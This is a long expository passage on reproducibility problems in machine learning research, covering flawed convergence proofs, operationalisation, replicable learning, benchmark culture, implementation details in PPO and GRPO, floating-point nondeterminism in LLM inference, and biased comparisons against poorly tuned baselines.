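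*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple game in which Adam fails. The loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. If C = 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best fixed choice is −1, the lowest value allowed. Gradient descent moves three units left and two units right in each cycle, and so reaches −1.

Reddi and colleagues set Adam's memory so short that, with C = 3, the newest squared slope makes up nine-tenths of v. After the steep round, v settles at about 8.2, and Adam moves 3/√8.2, or 1.05 units, to the left. In the next two rounds v falls to 1.7 and then 1.1, so Adam moves 0.76 and then 0.97 units to the right. Each cycle therefore takes it a net 0.68 units in the wrong direction, and it ends up at +1, the worst allowed point.

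The original proof assumed that Adam's effective step size, the learning rate divided by √v, never grows. That is true of gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate, but in this example Adam's effective step size nearly triples after the steep round. Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired algorithm, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, and gave a proof that it converges. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that this proof also contained a mistake, because it treated some changing settings as if they were equal, and they supplied a new proof.

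The original counterexample left out some of Adam's memory settings and sometimes needed very steep slopes. Heilman and Mohanty have since extended it to every fixed setting, with slopes no steeper than 3, and to popular related optimisers such as AdamW and Muon. Adam nevertheless remains more widely used than AMSGrad. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with Adam or AdamW at settings that the original counterexample already covered.

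Adam's original convergence theorem covered every possible sequence of losses, so one bad sequence, designed after the settings are known, is enough to refute it. Engineers, however, have a particular task and can change the settings until training works, and Heilman and Mohanty cite proofs that suitable settings exist for given losses. Adam is popular because it performs well in experiments. A convergence theorem in a paper that uses Adam is therefore weak evidence about whether the paper's results will replicate.

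In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common mistakes are in published AI papers. They built the GPT-5 checker mentioned earlier and ran it on 2,500 papers from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. It checked only for errors with a clear right answer, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Mathematical errors were the largest group, at 54.0 per cent. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged errors themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent.

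One confirmed error was a false theorem about networks that process graphs, which are sets of points that may be joined by lines. According to the theorem, such a network gives different graphs different outputs if each of its component functions gives different inputs different outputs. A reviewer refuted it with two graphs of two unconnected points each, labelled 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. If a layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the last step pools the numbers from before and after the swap, both graphs produce the collection 0, 1, 2, 3. In another paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

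Most of the errors were much less serious. The mathematical group includes misprints in equations, and the reviewers thought that only 86 of the 263 confirmed errors of all kinds could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. The checker was also somewhat better at finding mathematical errors than other kinds. It caught 67 per cent of the mathematical mistakes that the researchers planted in papers, and between 54 and 62 per cent of the others. Adjusting for this would reduce the mathematical share to about half. The study cannot show that proofs are less reliable than experiments, because the checker had instructions to ignore experimental design.

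Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, can eliminate derivation errors. A proof assistant would have rejected the claim that Adam's effective step size never grows, but it would have accepted the bound of 15, because that derivation is correct. It also cannot check whether a set of photographs consists of independent draws from one distribution, or whether an experiment's code implements the algorithm in the theorem.

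Papers also use theory to explain why a method works, partly because reviewers often ask for an explanation. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a network's layers so that within each small batch of examples they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This makes training much faster and more stable. They reasoned that whenever the earlier layers change, the later layers have to adapt to a new distribution of inputs. They called this "internal covariate shift" and believed their method worked by reducing it.

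Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise immediately after batch normalisation, changing the noise distribution at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a plain network without batch normalisation, yet the noisy network trained much better than the plain one and almost as well as one with batch normalisation and no noise. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

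Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation. They found that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. The slope at one point is then a good guide to the slope nearby, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps. Their evidence is less direct. They measured the smoothness and proved that batch normalisation increases it under certain conditions, but they did not remove the smoothness to check whether the benefit disappeared. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offered another explanation, that the method helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately.

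The speed-up from batch normalisation has replicated many times. A wrong explanation still misleads researchers, because they use explanations to predict where a method will work. Santurkar and colleagues tried several other ways of normalising that left the inputs less stable than no normalisation at all. Anyone who believed the covariate shift explanation would have expected these to be useless, but they worked about as well as batch normalisation.

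### From concept to measurement

The term "internal covariate shift" does not specify a measurement, so Santurkar and colleagues had to choose one before they could test anything. They began with the means and variances of a layer's inputs. They later used a second definition, based on how much the slope for one layer changes when the layers before it are updated. By this measure, too, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as networks without it, or more. A defender of the original explanation could still propose a third definition.

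Operationalisation means choosing a measurement to represent an abstract concept. Herrmann and colleagues consider its neglect one of the main problems of machine learning experiments, and the hardest of them to describe precisely. Psychologists routinely ask whether a questionnaire measures anxiety or something else. Machine learning researchers seldom ask such questions about their own concepts, perhaps because a mathematical definition makes a concept seem clear enough.

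"Cluster" is an example of a concept with too many definitions. Clustering algorithms sort unlabelled data into groups, such as customers with similar habits. Herrmann and colleagues describe two notions of what the groups are. Researchers usually think of the data as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, and of a cluster as a mode, or peak, where the points are densest. In the other notion, which comes from topology, the mathematics of shape, a cluster is a connected component, a set of points that are connected to each other and separate from the rest.

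Suppose 10,000 points lie on a line, half drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and half from one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The points form two clear peaks, so there are two clusters by the first definition. But the valley between the peaks contains hundreds of points, typically about 0.002 apart, so an algorithm that joins all points closer than some fixed distance will find one large cluster. Making that distance small enough to split the valley would first break the sparse outer edges into separate clusters.

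The opposite failure occurs when the points form two interlocking crescents that do not touch. The algorithm that joins nearby points separates the crescents perfectly, but one that fits two bell-shaped clumps will typically put the tip of each crescent in the wrong group.

Suppose one team reports that a clustering algorithm beats its rival on bell-shaped data, and a second team finds the reverse on crescents. The teams disagree because they mean different things by "cluster". Neither has made a mistake, and every theorem about the two algorithms may be true. The problem is harder to notice with real data, because there is usually no known right answer to compare with. Herrmann and colleagues think it unclear whether the two definitions even describe the same things in the world, and cite some evidence that methods based on one definition do not suit every clustering problem equally well.

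### Replicability as a property of an algorithm

Theorists have also turned replicability itself into a mathematical object. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define it as a property of a learning algorithm instead of a study. (They first called it "reproducibility" and changed the word when they learned of the ACM's definitions.) Their algorithm A receives a sample of data S and a string of random bits r. It is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution of the data,

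Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples from the same distribution. If ρ is 0.05, two laboratories that collect their own data and share r will get exactly the same output at least 95 per cent of the time. For a neural network, this would mean that all the weights are identical. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) still uses the definition in this form.

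The random string corresponds to the random seed in an ordinary experiment. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains that laboratories must share it because, for some learning tasks, no algorithm can meet the definition if each laboratory draws its own. The guarantee therefore holds for new data only if the seed stays the same.

Random rounding shows how an algorithm can satisfy this strict requirement. Suppose two laboratories sample emails and estimate that 61.2 and 61.8 per cent are spam. They divide the scale into intervals ten points wide, use the shared random string to decide where the intervals begin, and report the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. They will report the same number unless a boundary falls in the 0.6-point gap between their estimates, which has a probability of 6 per cent.

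Rounding alone can make the result wrong by up to five points. To reduce this error to one point, the laboratories need intervals two points wide. To keep the chance of disagreement at 6 per cent, their estimates must then be five times closer together, which takes about 25 times as much data. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that some increase in data is unavoidable. For estimates of this kind, ρ-replicability multiplies the necessary data by about 1/ρ², or 400 when ρ is 0.05.

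*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) examines weaker requirements, for example that the two outputs probably agree on any given case, even if they aren't identical overall. These can also require a lot of data. One of its algorithms needs data roughly in proportion to 1/(ρ⁴α⁷), where α is the allowed error, so halving both ρ and α multiplies the data by about 2,000.

Replicability has benefits beyond matching outputs. If an algorithm gives almost the same result for every sample, that result depends little on the accidents of any one sample. It is almost as if someone had chosen the classifier before seeing the data, so its training error is a reliable guide to its true error. For the same reason, the output reveals little about any individual in the data. *Stability is Stable* (2023) develops this connection with privacy and another with the safe reuse of data. Researchers can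 also test efficiently for replicability, which is much harder to do for the standard definition of privacy.

A replicable algorithm can still give wrong answers. One that ignores its data and labels every email spam is perfectly replicable, so theorists prove accuracy separately. They define accuracy, like replicability, relative to the distribution that produced the samples. If a hospital's records systematically mislabel a disease, two laboratories that draw samples from those records may produce the same wrong classifier. If the second laboratory uses another hospital's records, the definition of replicability does not guarantee that the classifiers will match.

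The definition also doesn't cover comparisons between methods, which most papers report. Two groups could use perfectly replicable training algorithms and still agree on a gain that comes entirely from tuning one method more than the other.

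## Building systems to raise a benchmark score

Engineers usually compare methods by running them and seeing which scores higher. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt sums up the procedure as letting researchers do anything they like with the training set, then ranking the resulting models on the held-out test set. Other people then compete to do better. Nobody has to prove that a method converges or explain why it works. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the resulting norm that researchers justify a new algorithm mainly by beating the best earlier score.

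### Shared data, shared code and open competition

The statistician Donoho (2023) makes the best-known case for this way of working in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He credits the field's speed to three things that researchers now share online: data, code that others can run, and challenges. A challenge is a public benchmark with competitors and a public ranking called a leaderboard. When all three are easy to access, a researcher can rerun another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a better score. Others then rerun and adjust the new version. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

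He argues for it by considering cases where one ingredient is missing. In much clinical research, the patient data are private, so groups can describe their methods but cannot test them on the same cases. In the million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009, entrants had the data and could see the ranking, but they did not generally share their code, so others couldn't build on it. When there are data and code but no challenge, anyone can check an analysis, but the community has no single score to improve.

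Donoho had not expected challenges to matter so much. In 1983 he supplied a dataset for one, at a time when statisticians might accept an interesting view of the data as a good entry. From the mid-1980s, competitions in language processing and biometrics, many funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, replaced such judgements with a scoring rule announced in advance. Donoho admits that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept a field that relied on leaderboards and had few theorems.

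The method has produced results that matter outside benchmark competitions. In CASP, a contest held since 1994, entrants predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their sequences. Scores rose gradually for decades and then jumped when DeepMind entered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts the Nobel Prize that followed in 2024 as the first for benchmark-driven research. Biologists want the structures themselves, so a program that does well at CASP is immediately useful to them.

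Donoho is less convincing about why progress has been fast. He says that progress seems slower in fields that lack one of the ingredients, but he supports this with examples rather than measurements. By his own rough estimate, the world's computing power has also grown 10,000-fold since smartphones began to spread, and that alone would have accelerated a field that depends on large computations.

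The sharing is also less frictionless than he describes. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists the replies that a journal published alongside his essay, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction". Wolter and Veeramacheneni give some idea of how much is missing in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025). They searched the public code of papers from three 2024 conferences for files that software engineers normally expect to find.

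Of 1,008 code repositories from ICML papers, 95 per cent had a readme file, which introduces the project. Only about half had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let other people view and copy a project but not otherwise use it. Only 39.2 per cent had one of the two standard files that list the external packages the code needs, although a single command creates either file. Roughly a quarter were set up to be installed as a package, and very few had automated tests. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for the list of packages, but its papers did no better.

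The search checked file names in the code as it stood in 2025. Some authors list their packages in other files, so 39.2 per cent is probably too low. A readme may also contain instructions that no longer work. Still, the figures are consistent with the missing files and broken dependencies that SAI's agents ran into. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that tests of neural networks are slow and expensive, and that a group can publish sooner by skipping them. The competition that Donoho praises therefore discourages some of the work that would make its results easy to rerun.

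Even perfect sharing would only guarantee reproducibility. Donoho warns that a winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that came first by luck, and he relies on the research community to notice. But his example of rapid adoption suggests that researchers do not always choose carefully. Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, had many competitors, and he concluded that it spread because it was the easiest to run and its plots were attractive, almost regardless of anything else.

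### Which part of the system raised the score

Leaderboards rank whole systems, but researchers usually credit a system's score to one idea. The most thorough attempt to separate the effect of the idea from that of the rest of the system comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Large changes to the policy are risky because the agent gathered its experience under the old policy, which makes that experience a poor guide to how a very different one would perform.

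An algorithm called TRPO, published in 2015, limits how far the policy may move in each update, which takes a lot of computation. Its successor PPO, from 2017, uses a cheaper device called clipping. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

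where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and the action was a good one, raising its probability to 1.2 times the old value increases the score, but raising it further adds nothing. PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and most people gave clipping the credit.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper had left out or barely mentioned and that the TRPO baselines lacked. None of them is specific to PPO. The program rescaled both the rewards and the agent's observations and cut off extreme values of each. It also started from specially chosen weights, lowered the learning rate during training, limited the size of each gradient, used a particular function between the network's layers, and restricted how fast the agent's estimates of future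 reward could change.

They had enough computing power to test every combination of only four of the nine changes, on two simulated robots. Rescaling the rewards, the special starting weights and the falling learning rate were all necessary for the highest reward. They then compared both algorithms with and without the code-level changes on three robots, training at least 80 agents for each average.

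| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code-level changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code-level changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, the full PPO program beat plain TRPO by 501 points. Switching only the algorithm from TRPO to PPO lowered the score by 56 points, and adding the code-level changes then raised it by 557. In the other order, adding the code-level changes to TRPO raised the score by 259 points, and switching to PPO raised it by another 242. There is no single correct way to divide the gain, because the effect of each part depends on what else is in the program. But on all three robots, in either order, the code-level changes account for more than half of the gain.

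On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes even beat PPO by 224 points. That result deserves some caution because the two algorithms did not get equal tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO and gave it one extra adjustment that PPO could not use, while PPO kept its standard combination.

They also removed clipping from PPO and again searched for good settings. The average score fell by 425 points on Walker2d and 142 on Hopper, and barely changed on Humanoid. On all three robots, this version scored higher than PPO with clipping but without the code-level changes. Clipping also failed to keep the probability ratios ρ within the intended range. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of each update, which is inside the limits, so clipping does not affect the first step, and that step can push ratios past the limits. In the experiments, the largest ratios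 repeatedly exceeded them.

Someone who only wants a robot to walk can download the whole program and doesn't need to know which line of code is responsible for its performance. But another group that builds only what the paper describes would get about 2,735 points on Walker2d, compared with 3,292 for the original program, and might conclude that PPO is no better than TRPO. A third group might add clipping to a different algorithm and see no benefit.

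Reinforcement learning is now also a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, and researchers write whole papers about details of this kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, report that the literature is full of contradictory advice. A widely used method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Another method, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

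Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.6. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.5 and −0.88. The division therefore gives extra weight to rare mistakes on easy questions, which may or may not help.

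The methods also differ in how they weight tokens (words or parts of words) in answers of different lengths. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. A third method, DAPO, weights all tokens equally.

Liu and colleagues tested these choices in one software framework, on two sizes of the Qwen3 model and on easy, medium and hard training questions. The effects of most techniques depended heavily on the setting. Leaving out the division helped when the training questions were easy. Counting all tokens equally helped models that had only had their initial training, but did little for those already tuned to follow instructions. So the contradictory papers may all have reported real results from different settings.

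They then combined two techniques with the basic PPO loss, and the combination beat GRPO and DAPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks. As in the PPO result, a few details did better than more elaborate named methods. But they proposed the winning combination themselves and tested only models from one family, so its performance may be as sensitive to the setting as that of the techniques they examined.

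*CodeScout* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using agents that search source code for the parts relevant to a problem. With the same learning rate, batch size and number of attempts, Dr. GRPO scored about three to five points higher than GRPO. The paper calls the range across algorithms relatively narrow and infers that the design of the reward and the software around the model probably matter more. That may well be true, but many papers would present a five-point gain as evidence of a better algorithm.

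### Rounding errors and long answers

A score can also change when the method, code and data stay the same. People who evaluate a language model often set its "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable next token. The same question should then always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't, because computers round the numbers they calculate with.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each operation. With three digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice has no effect. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, or 1008, which rounds to 1010, so the result depends on the order of addition. Language models usually run in a format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. The older FP32 format keeps about seven.

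Each probability a model calculates comes from a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how the work is divided. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel, and a server processes several users' questions together as a batch. A large batch has enough work for each core to add up whole sums by itself, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. On a public server, the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

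Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced varying LLM outputs to changes in batch size, correcting the popular explanation that cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its author, Horace He, multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results every time. The results changed only when the batch size did.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while in another run "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Every later token depends on those before it, so the two answers can end with different solutions.

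They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

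One problem on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is between two and three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90 per cent of the answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. Most of the changes in wording therefore either did not affect whether the answer was correct or cancelled out. A model that wrote short answers without a chain of reasoning varied by 1.7 points on AIME'24.

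Researchers can instead sample tokens at random according to the model's probabilities and average the results over many attempts. With 16 attempts per problem in BF16, the same DeepSeek model's average on AIME'24 still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so chance probably mattered more than rounding by then.

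Yuan and colleagues tested only models with up to eight billion weights, but Horace He found the same behaviour in one with 235 billion. He asked it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". He then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out the same.

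This repair slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, answering 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, built the same idea into it. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results still depend on the type of GPU, so a second laboratory with different chips may get different answers even with the repaired software. Calculating in FP32 also removes most of the variation between chips, but roughly doubles the time and memory a model needs.

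Rounding can affect training too. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two round differently. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made both programs calculate identical numbers. They describe only one run of each kind. If the effect is common, a group that tries a published training method with different software could see it fail for reasons unrelated to the method.

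Many researchers were unaware of such effects before language models became common. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues, who surveyed 900 people and found that 84 per cent did not know, or were unsure, that the way an experiment is implemented can change its result. In the same study, 16 nominally identical training runs of one network ended with test accuracies anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. (Random choices during training may have contributed to this spread.)

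### What the score is supposed to measure

Even if a model got the same score every time, that score would not settle what the model can do. Many language-model papers say that a method improves "reasoning", but they report the share of questions a model got right. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about the ability behind it. Choosing a measurement for "cluster" or "internal covariate shift" raises the same problem, but when the measurement is a benchmark, a whole community adopts the choice.

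In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They selected these from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, using keywords, then a language model and finally human judgement. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

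Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, which have several competing definitions or no clear one. Only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

The questions can also be a poor sample of the ability. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks relied entirely on material that happened to be easy to get, and another 27 per cent did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers. Other benchmarks also test a second ability. About a fifth required answers in a particular structured format, and a model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong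 may lose marks.

Two groups that follow their benchmarks' rules exactly can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about reasoning if one uses school word problems and the other uses logic puzzles. Benchmark makers could look for such conflicts by comparing their results with those of similar tests, but only 35.2 per cent did. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so most readers could not tell whether a gap between two models was larger than could be explained by chance or rounding.

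These percentages measure somewhat vague concepts. When two experts examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points in any of the figures would mean little, but the main pattern is too strong to come from disagreement between experts.

An engineer can reply that a benchmark needs no theory of reasoning if it consists of the job the model will actually do. This is a good defence of CASP, and of a benchmark in which models write working database queries from plain-language requests. But fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks like these.

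## Comparisons that favour the new method

Even with a suitable benchmark, researchers who propose a new method decide which datasets and older methods to include, how long to spend improving each method and which scores to report. They usually hope their own method will win, and they know it much better than the older ones. Herrmann and colleagues consider most such comparisons biased towards the new method, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

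### The best of twenty variants

In the invented photograph classifier example, the new training method scored 79.4 per cent and the usual one 78.2. Suppose the authors tried 20 variants of their method, perhaps with different learning rates or an extra layer, and reported the best. Suppose also that every variant has the same true score as the usual method, 78.2 per cent, but measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

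If the measured scores follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores lies above the true level by an average of

σ ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where σ is the standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. The formula considers each variant as a possible winner. If its score is z standard deviations above the true level, the chance that the other n − 1 variants all score lower is Φ(z)^(n−1). For n = 20 the integral is about 1.87, so the best variant scores on average 0.93 points too high. A baseline that the authors run once gains nothing on average. Selection alone would therefore produce more than three-quarters of the reported 1.2 points.

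The false gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.58 points with five to 1.25 with 100, so even a little trial and error can produce a sizeable one. A false win is also very likely, because the baseline and the 20 variants all have scores from the same distribution, and the baseline has only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. In the other 95 per cent of cases, the authors can truthfully report that their method scored higher.

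Giving the baseline 20 tries as well would cancel the bias on average. The researchers could also retrain the winning variant with a new seed and score it on data not used to choose it, which would bring its expected score back to 78.2. Readers cannot correct for the bias unless they know how many variants the researchers tried.

In real projects, some variants of a method are better than others, so part of the gain from trying several is genuine. The comparison with the baseline can still mislead, because the baseline might have gained just as much from the same effort.

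### Old methods with better settings

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested this on the language models of the time. The usual baseline was the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Earlier papers had reported better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automatic search. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same program, which used thousands of training runs to adjust the learning rate and several safeguards against overfitting.

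The table gives their results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights. The scores are perplexities. A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions of the next word are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| | Best earlier score | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
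| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to come from random variation between runs. They did not conclude that the LSTM was the best design in general, because on another dataset the larger versions of all three designs scored almost the same. They thought the highway network had improved least because its inventors had already tuned it more than earlier researchers had tuned the LSTM. They called this extra tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

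Reusing settings from another dataset can also handicap a baseline. When Melis and colleagues used settings tuned for Penn Treebank to train a small LSTM on a second collection of text, its perplexity was 83.2. Tuning the settings for that second collection lowered the perplexity to 69.1.

The best-known re-evaluation of this kind concerns recommender systems, which rank films or products by how likely a user is to want them. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences, each proposing a neural network for this task. They could get the code and data to work for only seven. They ran these seven networks with their inventors' settings and compared them with simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, trying 35 settings for each older method. The simple methods often beat six of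 the seven networks.

Many different choices can make a comparison favour a new method. The paper that introduced CMN, a recommendation network, did not report how the older methods were tuned, and it omitted the simplest one, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. On one of the paper's three datasets, that method put the item a user had chosen among its top five suggestions 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for CMN.

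The choice of metric affected how CVAE compared with simple methods. Its inventors measured the share of relevant items that appeared in unusually long lists of 50 to 300 recommendations. CVAE outperformed the simple methods only on some datasets, and only with lists of 100 or more. On one dataset, with a list of 50, a simple method found 18 per cent of the relevant items and CVAE found 8 per cent.

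SpectralCF found 50 per cent more of the relevant films than the best simple method when tested on its inventors' own split of a set of film ratings into training and test data. But popular films dominated the test data far more than they would have after a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the ratings at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the method did no better than recommending the most popular films. They asked the inventors about the discrepancy and received no explanation.

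Only Mult-VAE clearly beat the simple methods, by 10 to 20 per cent. It beat a well-tuned linear model by at most 5 per cent, and by almost nothing on one of the two metrics.

In the extended study *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) managed to run 12 of 26 neural recommenders. Only one was clearly better than all the older methods, and only on one dataset. The test was hard on the networks because each had to beat the best of up to 13 older methods, and picking the best result from so many gives the older methods an advantage. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the networks brought little progress than that any particular older method is superior.

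The main conference on recommender systems opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed the 51 papers the track had accepted by 2025. They credit these studies with better documentation and more transparency, but found that they relied on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and evaluation procedures. A method that happens to suit those datasets could still look better than it is.

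### Faster optimisers and better samplers

The same problem has appeared in research on large language models. Most of these models are trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm, and several papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW. At least five earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most papers had claimed for their new optimisers.

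Using identical settings for every optimiser makes a comparison unfair. Weight decay, for example, controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. AdamW works best with a value of about 0.1 and Lion, an alternative to it, with about 0.6, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

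After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best alternatives lost much of their lead as the models grew, and with 1.2 billion weights they were about 1.1 times as fast. Even that may overstate the saving, because Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text a model needed to reach a given error, and the fastest optimisers do more calculation per step. A good implementation keeps the extra work below 10 per cent, but this could still cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

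A group that stops training early to save money may pick the worse of two optimisers. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and the optimisers' ranking can reverse during this phase.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, mention another optimiser paper with a badly tuned baseline, a problem that the researcher who discovered it reported only on Twitter. As a worked example of what their proposed track might publish, they critique a paper selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

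That paper, *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), introduced a sampler called min-p. When a language model picks its next token at random, a sampler excludes the tokens that are too improbable. Min-p removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. A common alternative, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p made text better and more varied. Their paper had the 18th highest review score at the conference.

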